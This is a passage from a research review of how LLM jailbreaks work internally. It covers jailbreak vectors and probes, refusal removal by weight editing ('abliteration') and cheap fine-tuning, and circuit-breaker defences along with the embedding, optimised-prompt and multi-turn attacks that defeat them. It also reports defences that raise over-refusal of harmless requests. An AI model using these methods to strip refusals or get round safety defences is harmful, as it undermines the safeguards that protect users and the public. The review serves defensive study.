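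The team then subtracted the vector for one type of attack from the activations while the model processed previously successful attacks of every type. On those four models, the average success rate fell from 100% to less than 5%. Even a vector from meaningless suffixes worked against role-play and other readable attacks. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered the rate only to between 57% and 71%.

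However, attacks that can be stopped in the same way may still work differently. Most of the jailbreak vectors point away from harmfulness, so subtracting one pushes the model towards treating the request as harmful. A strong enough push might stop any attack, regardless of how it worked. Ball and colleagues tested this in part by removing the harmfulness component from each vector before subtracting it. The average attack success rate was then 48% on Vicuna 13B and 30% on Qwen 14B, compared with about 2% and 0.1% when they subtracted the full vectors. On MPT 7B, it was only 7%, compared with about 5%.

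Harmfulness therefore accounts for much of the effect in most of the models, but almost none of it in one. The vectors also remained similar to one another without the harmfulness component, so they share something else that the study did not identify. The attacks that lowered the harmfulness signal most were not the most successful, which suggests that lowering it is not the whole mechanism.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) concluded nearly the opposite, that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 methods and trained probes to predict from a prompt's activations whether an attempt would succeed. Across five models, the probes were about 70% to over 80% accurate on test attacks from methods they had been trained on. When tested on a method held out of training, their average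 accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. The main exception was the Mistral model, which had received no safety training.

The probes may also have failed because they detected which attack method was used rather than what made it succeed. In an earlier version of Kirch and colleagues' study, which covered only Gemma 7B, activations clustered by attack method, and some methods succeeded far more often than others. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the methods with high success rates, but it would fail on a new method even if every attack used the same mechanism.

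The evidence that the features are nonlinear is also mixed. A linear probe can only measure distance along a direction, while a nonlinear one can combine the numbers in an activation in more complicated ways. In the Gemma study, the linear probe predicted jailbreaks more accurately, both for familiar methods (93% against 87%) and for new ones (64% against 59%). But the nonlinear probe was much better for changing the model's behaviour. When the team altered activations until the nonlinear probe predicted a successful jailbreak, the rate of harmful answers rose from 17% to 74%, compared with only 26% when they used the linear probe.

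This shows that adding the same vector every time, as the linear method did, can miss something that matters. But the nonlinear method adjusted each activation repeatedly, which would have given it an advantage even if the features were mostly linear.

The two studies' results can be reconciled, even though their conclusions appear to conflict. Kirch and colleagues tested whether one classifier could predict which prompts would succeed, while Ball and colleagues tested whether one intervention could stop prompts that had already succeeded. If attacks disturb a model in different ways but all have to prevent the same later refusal, the classifier will transfer badly and the intervention will transfer well. This explanation fits both sets of results, although neither study tested it directly.

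### What happens after the answer begins

Most of these measurements stop just before the model writes its first word. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks seven attacks on five models through the answer, one token at a time. It uses probes to classify the activations as harmful or safe, and looks for the attention heads that contribute most directly to words of refusal, such as "Sorry", or of agreement, such as "Sure".

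On Llama 2 7B, the probes separated ordinary harmful and safe requests with about 99% accuracy from the middle layers onwards. Some jailbreak prompts looked safe to the probes through the last layer. Others looked safe in the early layers but harmful by the end, and the model could still answer them.

In the same model, one attention head stood out for refusal and another for agreement. The table shows how active each was on a few kinds of input. For the refusal head, a score of 1 is its normal activity on harmful requests. For the agreement head, it is the normal activity on harmless ones.

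| Input to Llama 2 7B | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Evolved template (GPTFuzz) | 0.07 | 0.28 |

He and colleagues state that every attack suppresses refusal and strengthens agreement, but their figures vary by attack. The suffix left the refusal head at full strength and turned the agreement head almost fully on. The evolved template did nearly the reverse. Only the nested fiction clearly suppressed refusal and strengthened agreement. This fits the competing objectives described in *Jailbroken* better than an account based on refusal alone, because a model can comply when the signal to refuse is still present but a signal to help outweighs it.

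The result for suffixes also limits what we can learn from Arditi and colleagues' example, in which the suffix did weaken the heads behind refusal. Both results may be correct, because the studies chose their heads by different criteria, but we can't generalize either one to all suffixes.

Following the whole answer showed that in some attacks, the model began by refusing and then provided the harmful material anyway. In one example on Llama 2 7B, the refusal head was strongly active for the first few tokens and the activations looked like those of an ordinary refusal. Both signals then faded, and the model began to help. A measurement taken just before the answer would correctly predict the initial refusal but miss the later failure. Explaining how refusal begins is therefore not enough to explain why these attacks succeed.

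Across the five models, prompts that looked safer to the probes also tended to shift the important heads further, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. Squared, these correlations mean that each measure accounts for about 41% to 62% of the variation in the other, which leaves much unexplained. The heads were mostly in later layers, and the team chose them for their direct effect on the model's words, so they may be acting on a result computed by earlier components. All five models belong to the Llama family or derive from it, so finding the same important heads in Llama 2 and Vicuna is not independent confirmation.

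### One lever against every route

These gaps should matter more to defenders than to attackers, because defenders have to deal with whichever attack comes next. An attacker needs only one change that produces a harmful answer and does not need to know why other changes would work.

A defender would want probes that recognise unfamiliar attacks, but the probes trained by Kirch and colleagues did this poorly. Even so, an attack on Gemma 7B guided by their nonlinear probe succeeded more reliably than 34 of the 35 methods in the probe's training data. The team also used this probe defensively and cut the rate of harmful answers from 17% to 6%. However, they tested the defence on harmful requests without jailbreaks, so the result is weak evidence that it would work against an attacker trying to get round it.

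A simple model makes the argument more precise. Suppose an attacker can choose among $n$ routes, and route $i$ costs $c_i$ in time or money. The cost of a successful attack is the cost of the cheapest route:

$$C = \min(c_1, \ldots, c_n)$$

If three routes to a jailbreak take 1, 2 and 50 hours, a defence that blocks the first adds only an hour to the attacker's work. Blocking the first two forces the attacker to spend 50 hours, even though the defender's explanation is still incomplete. A partial explanation can therefore be very useful if it covers all the quick routes. But the defender can't learn from the explanation which routes it has missed or how long they take.

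The argument fails if every route passes through a shared step. If the defender can add a cost $b$ at that step, the attacker has to pay

$$C = b + \min(c_1, \ldots, c_n)$$

whichever route they take. The defender needs to understand the shared step but not the routes that lead to it. Ball and colleagues' results are the best evidence here for such a bottleneck, and a later training study also found four types of attack acting on the refusal direction. By contrast, the suffix that left Llama 2's refusal head fully active suggests that some attacks can go round part of the bottleneck, and MPT 7B's results suggest that its location varies between models.

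Finding a bottleneck is also not enough to defend it. Pushing a model towards refusal stops many attacks, but in the study of 11 categories, every direction tested also increased refusals of harmless requests. Subtracting jailbreak vectors reduced Qwen 14B's score on a test of general knowledge by 16 percentage points, although Ball and colleagues had not tuned the method to limit the damage. A practical defence must either recognise when to intervene or make the shared step harder to disrupt.

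A bottleneck, meaning a step shared by many refusals, helps the defender most when the model is hosted, because only the developer can then act on it directly. If the model's weights are open, an attacker can disable most of those refusals with a single edit to that step.

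## Have the explanations made attacks easier?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can edit its weights so that it can no longer write to the refusal direction. Practitioners call this "abliteration". It is one form of refusal removal, which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing. How much abliteration helped attackers depends on what they could already do without it.

### What the edit costs and achieves

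Arditi and colleagues estimate that editing a model with 70 billion parameters this way costs less than $5 in computing. The method needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers. Editing the weights has exactly the same effect as ablating the direction while the model runs, so the earlier ablation results also apply to the edit.

The edit's success varies widely by model. On 159 HarmBench behaviours, it succeeded between 75% and 84% of the time on three Qwen models, with or without the default system prompt. As with the 7B version, the prompt mattered much more on Llama 2 70B, where it cut the success rate from 62.9% to 4.4%. With the prompt in place, an older attack that searches for a separate adversarial suffix for each request succeeded on that model 36% of the time.

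The edit did little damage to the models' other abilities. Arditi and colleagues tested the largest model from each of five families on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, and no score changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse to discuss, so the fall may come from removing refusals rather than from general damage.

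### What fine-tuning could already do

Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) could remove refusals before anyone had published the refusal direction. In October 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported doing this on one GPU for less than $200 in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. Their 70B model refused only about 1% of requests on two refusal benchmarks and kept its performance on two general ones. HarmBench measures attack success rather than refusals, but nothing here suggests that the later edit based on the refusal direction was more thorough.

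Fine-tuning was also getting cheaper, because of general improvements in training methods unrelated to refusal, so the saving was smaller than the fall from $200 to $5 suggests. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) used standard fine-tuning to remove the refusals of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and those of the 8B version in five minutes for less than 50 cents. Volkov also examined the direction-based edit and judged it cheaper still, because it needs no training, but by then switching to it could save an attacker only a couple of dollars.

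The reduction in data was more substantial. Volkov fine-tuned on two private collections of about 5,000 and 18,000 question-and-answer pairs, which somebody first had to write or gather. The direction-based edit needs only requests, without answers. This advantage has since shrunk. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on protecting open-weight models, notes that a handful of harmful examples can weaken safety training and that a newer form of fine-tuning removes it using a single prompt with no answer.

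Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, compared fine-tuning with direction-based attacks on the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. A short fine-tuning run scored 0.727, and the strongest of several direction-based attacks scored 0.832. That gap means little, because they chose the best of several direction-based attacks but used only one fine-tuning setting.

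Fine-tuning scored between 0.705 and 0.790 against all seven defended versions of the model, so none of the defences made much difference to it. The direction-based attacks scored up to 0.701 against some defences but less than 0.15 against three, although one of those three worked by making the model refuse everything. If these results hold for larger models, an attacker blocked from using the direction-based edit can fine-tune the model instead.

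### Refusal removal on newer models

Arditi and colleagues tested models released in 2023 and 2024. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) applied several kinds of edit to newer models and measured how many of 972 harmful requests they still refused. The table gives the results for the four larger new models. The "simple edit" removes a single difference-in-means direction, as Arditi and colleagues did.

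| Model | Refusals before editing | After the simple edit | After the best edit tested | Did the best edit use a direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% | Yes |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 90.1% | 0.6% | No |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 68.3% | 10.8% | No |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% | Yes |

The simple edit now works poorly on most of these models and did nothing useful on Gemma. Refined versions still work well on two of the four. On the other two, the best method adjusted the weights by optimisation, without looking for a refusal direction. Like the original method, it contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, but it doesn't depend on any theory of how the model represents refusal.

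These figures come from one run of each method with a limited search budget. Repeat runs on two smaller models had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, too little to explain the gaps between the simple edit and the best one. The budget matters more, since other people have released edited versions of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B that refused 1.4% and 0.7% of the same requests.

Newer models were not always harder to edit than their predecessors. On average across the direction-based methods, the newer Olmo kept 37 percentage points more refusals than the older one, while the newer Mistral kept about one point fewer. Attackers can therefore still remove refusals by editing weights, even where the single-direction method no longer works.

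### Public uptake

People were publishing models without refusals well before Arditi and colleagues previewed their explanation of the refusal direction in April 2024. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 such models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The number of new ones grew from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. This growth began a year before the preview, so the explanation can't have started it.

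The explanation may later have sped up the release of models with their safety training removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind, and 8,164 repackaged copies, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. These totals include both fine-tuned and direction-edited models. The two studies used different search methods, so their counts are not comparable. For the first 22 months, people published about 89 new originals a month. In late 2025, a free program that automates the direction-based edit appeared, and the average rose to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of accounts producing such models rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

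The program accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, the program produced about 180 of the 338 models a month and other methods produced more than 150. The output from other methods alone would be well above the earlier rate, so some of the increase must have had another cause.

Still, this is the best evidence that the explanation helped people who wanted to remove refusals. The program passes the lineage test because it automates the edit that Arditi and colleagues described. But it appeared about a year and a half after they published, and it attracted new users because they no longer needed to understand the model's internals. Someone could perhaps have packaged fine-tuning in the same way, so it is harder to establish how much the explanation added.

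There is less evidence about what people do with these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend them. A language model classified 25% of the projects as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, but nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. The number of projects began to rise quickly in mid-2025, when the models were becoming easier to install but before the automated program existed, so the later surge in supply does not explain the growth in use. A published project is also not evidence that anyone has been harmed.

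### Attacks that needed no explanation

Explanations can also help attackers who change only the input. In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) used explanations to find adversarial inputs within minutes for four open models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Their success rates were 80% to 95%, compared with 0% to 85% for a standard search.

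But attackers can also do very well without any account of the model's internals. Nasr and colleagues defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, using three kinds of automated attack. Each tries some inputs, scores the results and uses the scores to improve the next attempt. One follows gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. Another trains a language model to write better attacks, and the third keeps and varies the most promising inputs. More than 500 people also took part in the team's red-teaming contest.

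Only the gradients here require access to the model's internals. Nasr and colleagues called current gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommended working directly on the text.

The 12 defences covered most of the common approaches. Some reword the model's instructions, some train the model on known attacks, some add a separate filter, and some rely on a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Only two were mainly intended to stop jailbreaks. One adds a safety prompt optimised against earlier attacks, and the automated attacks beat it 96% to 98% of the time. The other, circuit breakers, is a training method that acts on the activations behind harmful output. The attack that trained a language model to write inputs succeeded against it on 100% of the HarmBench requests, even though this attack learns only from the target model's responses.

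The other ten defences were mainly meant to stop prompt injection, so the study is better evidence that published defences are weak in general than that jailbreaks in particular are easy. The automated attack was also less successful against one filter (71%) than against three others (more than 90%).

One result suggests that attackers do benefit from understanding how a defence works, which is separate from understanding how the model represents harm. A defence with a hidden check stopped about a quarter of the attacks when the attacker knew nothing about it, but only 5% when the attacker knew its full design, which its designers had published.

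Nasr and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need an explanation, but not that one would be useless, because they didn't try an explanation-based attack on the same defences with the same budget. If an attack already succeeds more than 90% of the time, an explanation can add fewer than 10 percentage points to the success rate, but it could still save a great deal of work. A standard search for a single short suffix makes about 256,000 queries to the model, according to the team's figures, and a contest with 500 participants also takes a lot of work. Winninger and colleagues' results suggest that knowing what to look for inside the model can shorten such a search considerably, at least on small models.

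### How much the explanations added

Arditi and colleagues accepted that their method made it slightly easier to remove refusal from open-weight models, but argued that it "does not substantially alter the risk profile of open sourcing models" because people could already do the same thing by fine-tuning. This has held up well as a claim about what a determined attacker can achieve. Fine-tuning was already effective in 2023, cost a few dollars by mid-2024, and gets past defences that stop their direction-based edit.

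The claim is weaker if the risk also depends on how many people can remove refusals and how soon they do it after a release. Volkov notes that a good version of Llama 3 70B without refusals became public within 20 days, and cites a direction-based edit as the example. The later jump in the number of producers also counts against the claim. However, most people who want such a model can download one that someone else has edited, and people had been sharing models without refusals since 2023. The explanation probably made these models more numerous and quicker to appear, which is a smaller change than making them possible.

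For hosted models, the gain depends on whether inputs found on an open model still work there. Winninger and colleagues' inputs transferred extremely poorly between models. Huang, Shah and colleagues had more success in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2025). Adding the refusal direction to an existing search raised its success rate from 56% to 76% on GPT-4o and from 60% to 86% on GPT-4o-mini. They tested 50 requests, so the gains were 10 and 13 extra successes. OpenAI has since replaced both models with much stronger ones.

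That is a real gain over the same search without the explanation, and it may matter more than it appears to from the percentages. Trial and error against a hosted model can take many queries, which gives the company a chance to notice and block the account. An attacker who has prepared an input on an open model may need to send it only once. But the contest participants succeeded with limited information about the systems they were attacking, and none of them needed to know that a refusal direction existed.

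## Did circuit breakers come from an explanation, and have they lasted?

Developers can change a model's activations too. The best-known defence of this kind is circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but the model can still write harmful text if an attack gets past the refusal. Zou and colleagues' training method, representation rerouting, changes the model's activations while it writes such text, so that a harmful answer breaks down into nonsense soon after it starts.

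Every jailbreak has to end with the model writing something harmful, so circuit breakers are meant to stop attacks at that step. This approach relies on the activations behind harmful text being much the same whichever attack produced it.

### Where the method came from

Zou and colleagues trace circuit breakers to two sources other than the refusal direction, and they don't cite Arditi and colleagues. The dates might suggest a connection, because Arditi and colleagues' preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, appeared on 27 April 2024, before the circuit-breaker paper on 6 June. Their full paper followed later in June.

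One is representation engineering, which studies and controls a model through its activations as a whole instead of tracing individual neurons and attention heads. Zou and Phan are also listed first and second on *Representation Engineering*, the 2023 paper behind the approach. It included vectors that make a model more resistant to attack, and a way of training a model towards chosen activations. The other source is RMU, an unlearning method, which tries to make a model lose particular knowledge. RMU pushes the activations for hazardous knowledge towards a fixed random direction, and Zou and colleagues describe their work as an expansion of it.

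In *Circuit Breaking* (2023), Li, Davies and a colleague tried to find the components responsible for harmful behaviour and remove them. Zou and colleagues judged such methods insufficient. Their defence shares a name with this piece of mechanistic interpretability but works differently.

Representation engineering also influenced the work on the refusal direction. After the preview appeared, critics on the forum alleged that it repeated a result from the 2023 paper. Arditi replied that the section they cited did not cover getting a model to stop refusing. A demonstration in the 2023 project's code did, but only for one prompt on one model, and Arditi's team had not known about it. Arditi also said the team "definitely drew inspiration" from the 2023 paper but that their work was quite distinct. Zou took part in this exchange and so knew about the preview, but that does not show that it influenced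 the circuit-breaker paper. It seems more likely that both projects drew on representation engineering.

In the circuit-breaker paper, the team used their own earlier method to extract directions linked to refusal, and attacked the finished model with them. They also suggested rerouting harmful activations onto a refusal direction, but left this for future work. The method they tested does not use a refusal direction.

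Circuit breakers therefore did not come from the refusal direction explanation. They do rest on a looser explanation of jailbreaks, that safety training adds a refusal but leaves the internal states that produce harmful text where attacks can still reach them. The team chose what to target based on that explanation. But the training needs only examples of harmful text, and it would run the same way if nobody knew how a model represents harm.

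### How representation rerouting works

The team started with two collections of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which they generated with a language model that does not refuse. They discarded examples that closely resembled HarmBench's because they planned to test on HarmBench. The retain set contains text on which the model's behaviour should stay the same, such as ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful. For Llama 3, it also contains refusals.

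A model that already refuses well poses a problem, because a harmful request may put it in the state that leads to a refusal rather than the one that leads to a harmful answer. For Llama 3, the team therefore added training examples that contained harmful answers without the requests. This cut the average attack success rate across six kinds of test from 5.8% to 2.5%.

During training, one copy of the model stays frozen while the other has small trainable additions to its weights. Both copies read the same text, and the training compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. Let $a$ be the frozen copy's activation and $a'$ the trainable copy's. On harmful text, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is the cosine similarity between the two, with a cut-off at zero:

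$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{a \cdot a'}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert a' \rVert}\right)$$

On the retain set, the loss is the distance between them:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert a - a' \rVert$$

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the original is $(1, 0)$. The table gives the loss for several new activations, for text from each set.

| New activation | Cosine similarity | Loss if the text is harmful | Loss if the text is in the retain set |
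|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 2 |

On harmful text, turning the activation to $(0.6, 0.8)$ reduces the loss from 1 to 0.6, and turning it through a right angle reduces the loss to 0. Turning it further has no effect because the loss is cut off at 0. Stretching it to $(2, 0)$ leaves the loss at 1 because cosine similarity ignores length. On the retain set, any movement increases the loss.

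The total loss combines the two, with weights that change over the course of training:

$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right) L_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

Here $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the total number of steps, and $\alpha$ sets the overall scale. For Llama 3, $\alpha$ was 10, so the weights were 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 and 5 at the end. Training puts almost all the weight on disrupting harmful text at first, then gradually shifts weight to undoing the side effects. Training took about 20 minutes on one GPU.

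Rerouting can change an activation in any direction, whereas ablation changes it along only one. Llama-3-8B's activations contain 4,096 numbers, so an activation perpendicular to the original could lie anywhere in the other 4,095 dimensions. The loss is the same for all of them, so it doesn't steer the model towards a polite refusal, and an interrupted answer often turns into gibberish as a result.

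Zou and colleagues checked where training had changed the activations by giving the trained models the opening words of a harmful answer. At layer 5, before the targeted layers, the activations stayed close to the originals. In later layers they changed greatly. In most examples this happened before the model generated any text of its own, but in one it happened only after the model had started writing. These few examples suggest that the training acts where the team intended.

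It is less clear how much rerouting improved on RMU. Training with RMU's loss did not work on Llama 3. It did work on Mistral 7B, where attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 7.0% with rerouting. But rerouting did less damage to the model, which scored 7.5 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 7.1 with RMU's loss.

### The original results

The team tested the defence on versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, scored the results with HarmBench's judge, and checked those scores by hand. The table gives the attack success rates for some of the ten tests and the average for all ten.

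| Test | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers | Mistral-7B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Prompts refined by another model (PAIR) | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| Answer already begun for the model | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Directions linked to refusal | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |
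| Optimised input embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

The models' general ability hardly changed. MT-Bench scores fell from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama and from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral, and the average of six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by half a point on Llama and not at all on Mistral.

The most successful attack on the original Llama model used directions linked to refusal, and circuit breakers stopped it in most cases. The explanation behind the defence predicts this result, because if the training disrupts harmful text itself, an attacker who suppresses the refusal still won't get a usable answer.

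Zou and colleagues also compared their Mistral model with circuit breakers to R2D2, a version of Mistral trained against one attack, the adversarial suffix. Suffix attacks succeeded 7.8% of the time against R2D2 and 11.2% against the circuit-breaker model. But an attack that searches through many rewordings of a request succeeded 68.7% of the time against R2D2 and only 17.5% against the circuit-breaker model. This supports their claim that circuit breakers generalise better to new attacks, although the two models also differed in the rest of their training.

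The method also seemed to work outside ordinary chat. It cut the success rate of adversarial images from 91% to 14% on a model that reads images. In tests that forced a Llama agent to begin its response with a tool call, the method cut the share of harmful actions from 82% to 14%.

On 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. The team called the increase modest, which is fair given that Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%.

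These tests are limited because nobody had redesigned an attack to beat circuit breakers. Some of the attacks searched for inputs using the defended model itself, which is harder to resist than a fixed list of old prompts, but they used standard settings. The team had also chosen its training settings by checking the model against fixed attacks from another part of HarmBench.

### Stronger tests

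The strongest attack in the original tests manipulated input embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer. An attacker with the model's weights can supply these directly, including numbers that no text would produce. Zou and colleagues called this attack unrealistically strong and offered its low success rates as evidence that the defence could withstand close to the worst case.

Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, had raised those rates to 100%. They did so in two stages:

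| Version of the embedding attack | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Improved search, at no extra cost | 51.7% | 57.2% |
| Improved search and several answers per attack | 100% | 100% |

The second row is more informative, because drawing several answers by itself raises the success rate. An increase from about 10% to about 50% with no extra computation means the original test badly underestimated the attack.

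Schwinn and Geisler pointed out that the same attack also succeeded 100% of the time against Llama 2, Vicuna and a Mistral model, all without circuit breakers. So it doesn't show that circuit breakers are useless or worse than other defences. Schwinn and Geisler also accepted that the attack is unrealistic for a proprietary model, though it is realistic for an open-weight one.

In the same month, the research group Confirm Labs found problems that apply to text as well. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports a new attack that uses the model's internal activations to choose the words of a prompt. The attacker needs the weights to find the prompt, but the prompt itself is ordinary text. The attack broke the Llama model easily, even when the researchers required the prompt to be fluent. They also found the model moderately vulnerable to a standard search after they changed the search's target text.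 One reader objected that they had tuned and tested this second attack on a single example, which is little evidence of how often it would work.

Confirm Labs' results on harmless requests were also much worse than the original ones. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 4% to 38.5%. The discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* partly explains the difference. One of the researchers reran the WildChat test and got results similar to Zou and colleagues', so neither figure was a mistake. OR-Bench contains far more borderline requests than WildChat, and a model is likely to go wrong on those. The researcher also found that mentioning crime could trigger a refusal of an innocent request. For example, the model would not help someone with Covid who asked how to get treatment "without breaking the law".

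Another participant replied that the model could not simply be reacting to particular words, because it also refused harmful requests that contained none of them, including requests in French. That seems right, but the over-refusal means that some of the fall in attack success may come from a lower threshold for what counts as harmful. The same researcher nevertheless called circuit breakers a major step forward.

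The 2025 attack by Nasr and colleagues beat circuit breakers on every HarmBench request. It was more damaging because it didn't need the model's weights, so it could work on a hosted model. Circuit breakers are therefore not a durable fix.

### Is the defence independent of the attack?

Nasr and colleagues discuss circuit breakers under the heading of training against existing attacks, and say that such defences generate adversarial examples and train on them. Zou and colleagues, who developed circuit breakers, describe the method as "attack-agnostic" and contrast it with that kind of training.

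The algorithm fits Zou and colleagues' description better. It trains on harmful requests and answers, without searching for jailbreaks or including a collection of them. The closest it comes to using an attack is a set of harmful answers without requests, which put the model in the position it would be in after a successful attack. R2D2, by contrast, trains against an attack.

But Nasr and colleagues' wider criticism, that a defence trained on a fixed set of examples depends on how well it generalises to others, does apply to circuit breakers. They are trained on examples of harmful content rather than attacks. To see how much the content mattered, Zou and colleagues trained separate versions of Llama 3 on six categories of harm and tested each version on all six. Average attack success rates were between 0% and 8.2% when a version was tested on its own category. Against the version trained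 only on cybercrime, 4.4% of attacks seeking help with cybercrime succeeded, compared with 80.1% of those seeking misinformation. Versions trained on broader categories generalised better, as did the versions of Mistral. A developer using the method therefore still has to anticipate most kinds of harmful answer, though not every attack.

A more serious problem is the evidence against Zou and colleagues' claim that the activations behind a harmful output do not depend on the attack that elicits it. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) reported this evidence in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They studied an attack called Crescendo, in which a conversation begins with innocent questions and moves gradually towards a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that they had designed and tested circuit breakers for single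 requests.

For each of ten harmful goals, the team ran 20 automated attempts against the Llama model with circuit breakers. Of these, 54.2% succeeded, only slightly fewer than against the original model. The exact figure is uncertain because another language model judged which attempts succeeded, and its judgments did not always match the researchers'. The team therefore carried out five attacks by hand, confirmed that they worked, and used them to study the activations.

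They trained a probe to distinguish the model's activations on Zou and colleagues' circuit-breaker set from those on the retain set, and it was 99.9% accurate. They then measured what share of the tokens in the harmful answer at the end of each conversation the probe labelled harmful, varying how much of the conversation the model was given. The share fell as the model was given more. When it was given the whole conversation, its activations on most of the answer were closer to those on the retain set. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the activations on the same answer moved towards the harmful cluster.

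Comparing identical answers rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that Crescendo produces milder text. The probe may have learned a difference in style instead of harm, but the circuit breakers were trained on the same two collections, so the probe is still a reasonable guide to when the defence will activate. This evidence suggests that the activations behind harmful text depend on the preceding context, and that an attack can avoid the defence by changing that context.

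The number of turns does not seem to matter in itself. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted the conversation into a single message, the probe's results were nearly identical and the attack generally still worked. They note that this isn't a practical attack, because the attacker has to supply the model's earlier answers. But the results suggest that the defence is weak here because it lacks training on long, innocent-looking contexts.

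An explanation also helped diagnose a weakness in this defence. The original tests showed that circuit breakers stopped most single-request attacks, but later tests showed that they did not stop attacks spread over a conversation. Researchers examined the activations and found a plausible reason for the difference, which a developer could use to decide what training data to add.

### How much protection is left?

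A defence that fails against the strongest attacks may still stop weaker ones, or make attackers work harder. In the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one participant argued that making a suffix attack take four times as many runs to succeed would be a very strong result, even if the attack sometimes got through. None of the adaptive tests measured this.

There is some indirect evidence. Some attacks sample many variations of a request, and their success rate rises with the number of attempts along a fairly regular curve. John Hughes, who worked on a study of such attacks, wrote in December 2024 that circuit breakers slightly changed the slope of this curve as well as its starting point. He contrasted this with an earlier study of another attack, in which training on examples of the attack left the slope unchanged. An attacker can overcome a change in the starting point alone by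 making a fixed multiple of the original attempts, but if the curve is also flatter, that multiple keeps growing. The circuit breaker result comes from one family of attacks.

Circuit breakers also still stop many older attacks. *JULI* (2025) tested four on the Llama model and scored how harmful the answers were. Three scored between 1.37 and 1.95, compared with 1.40 for the baseline, so they achieved little or nothing. The paper's own attack scored 3.08. The fourth older attack scored 4.28, but it needs a version of the model without safety training. *JULI* says this is often impractical, although it is easy for Llama 3 because Meta has published the base model.

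A more recent comparison suggests that the benefit varies a great deal between models. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, used circuit breakers as a baseline for a defence of their own:

| Attack | Llama-2-7B | With circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | 11.5% | 4.8% | 9.0% | 3.7% |
| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 20.8% | 7.1% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
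| Mixture of six methods | 21.2% | 11.2% | 16.4% | 14.8% |

Circuit breakers cut the success rate of the two individual attacks by more than half on both models. On a collection of 70,000 prompts from six methods, they cut it by nearly half on Llama 2 but by only about a tenth on Llama 3. These reductions are much smaller than the tenfold reduction in the original paper, although the attacks were different and the undefended models were already refusing most of them. Teams also have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's, so these figures may somewhat understate how well circuit breakers work. All of these tests are static, and the protection against a determined attacker would be lower.

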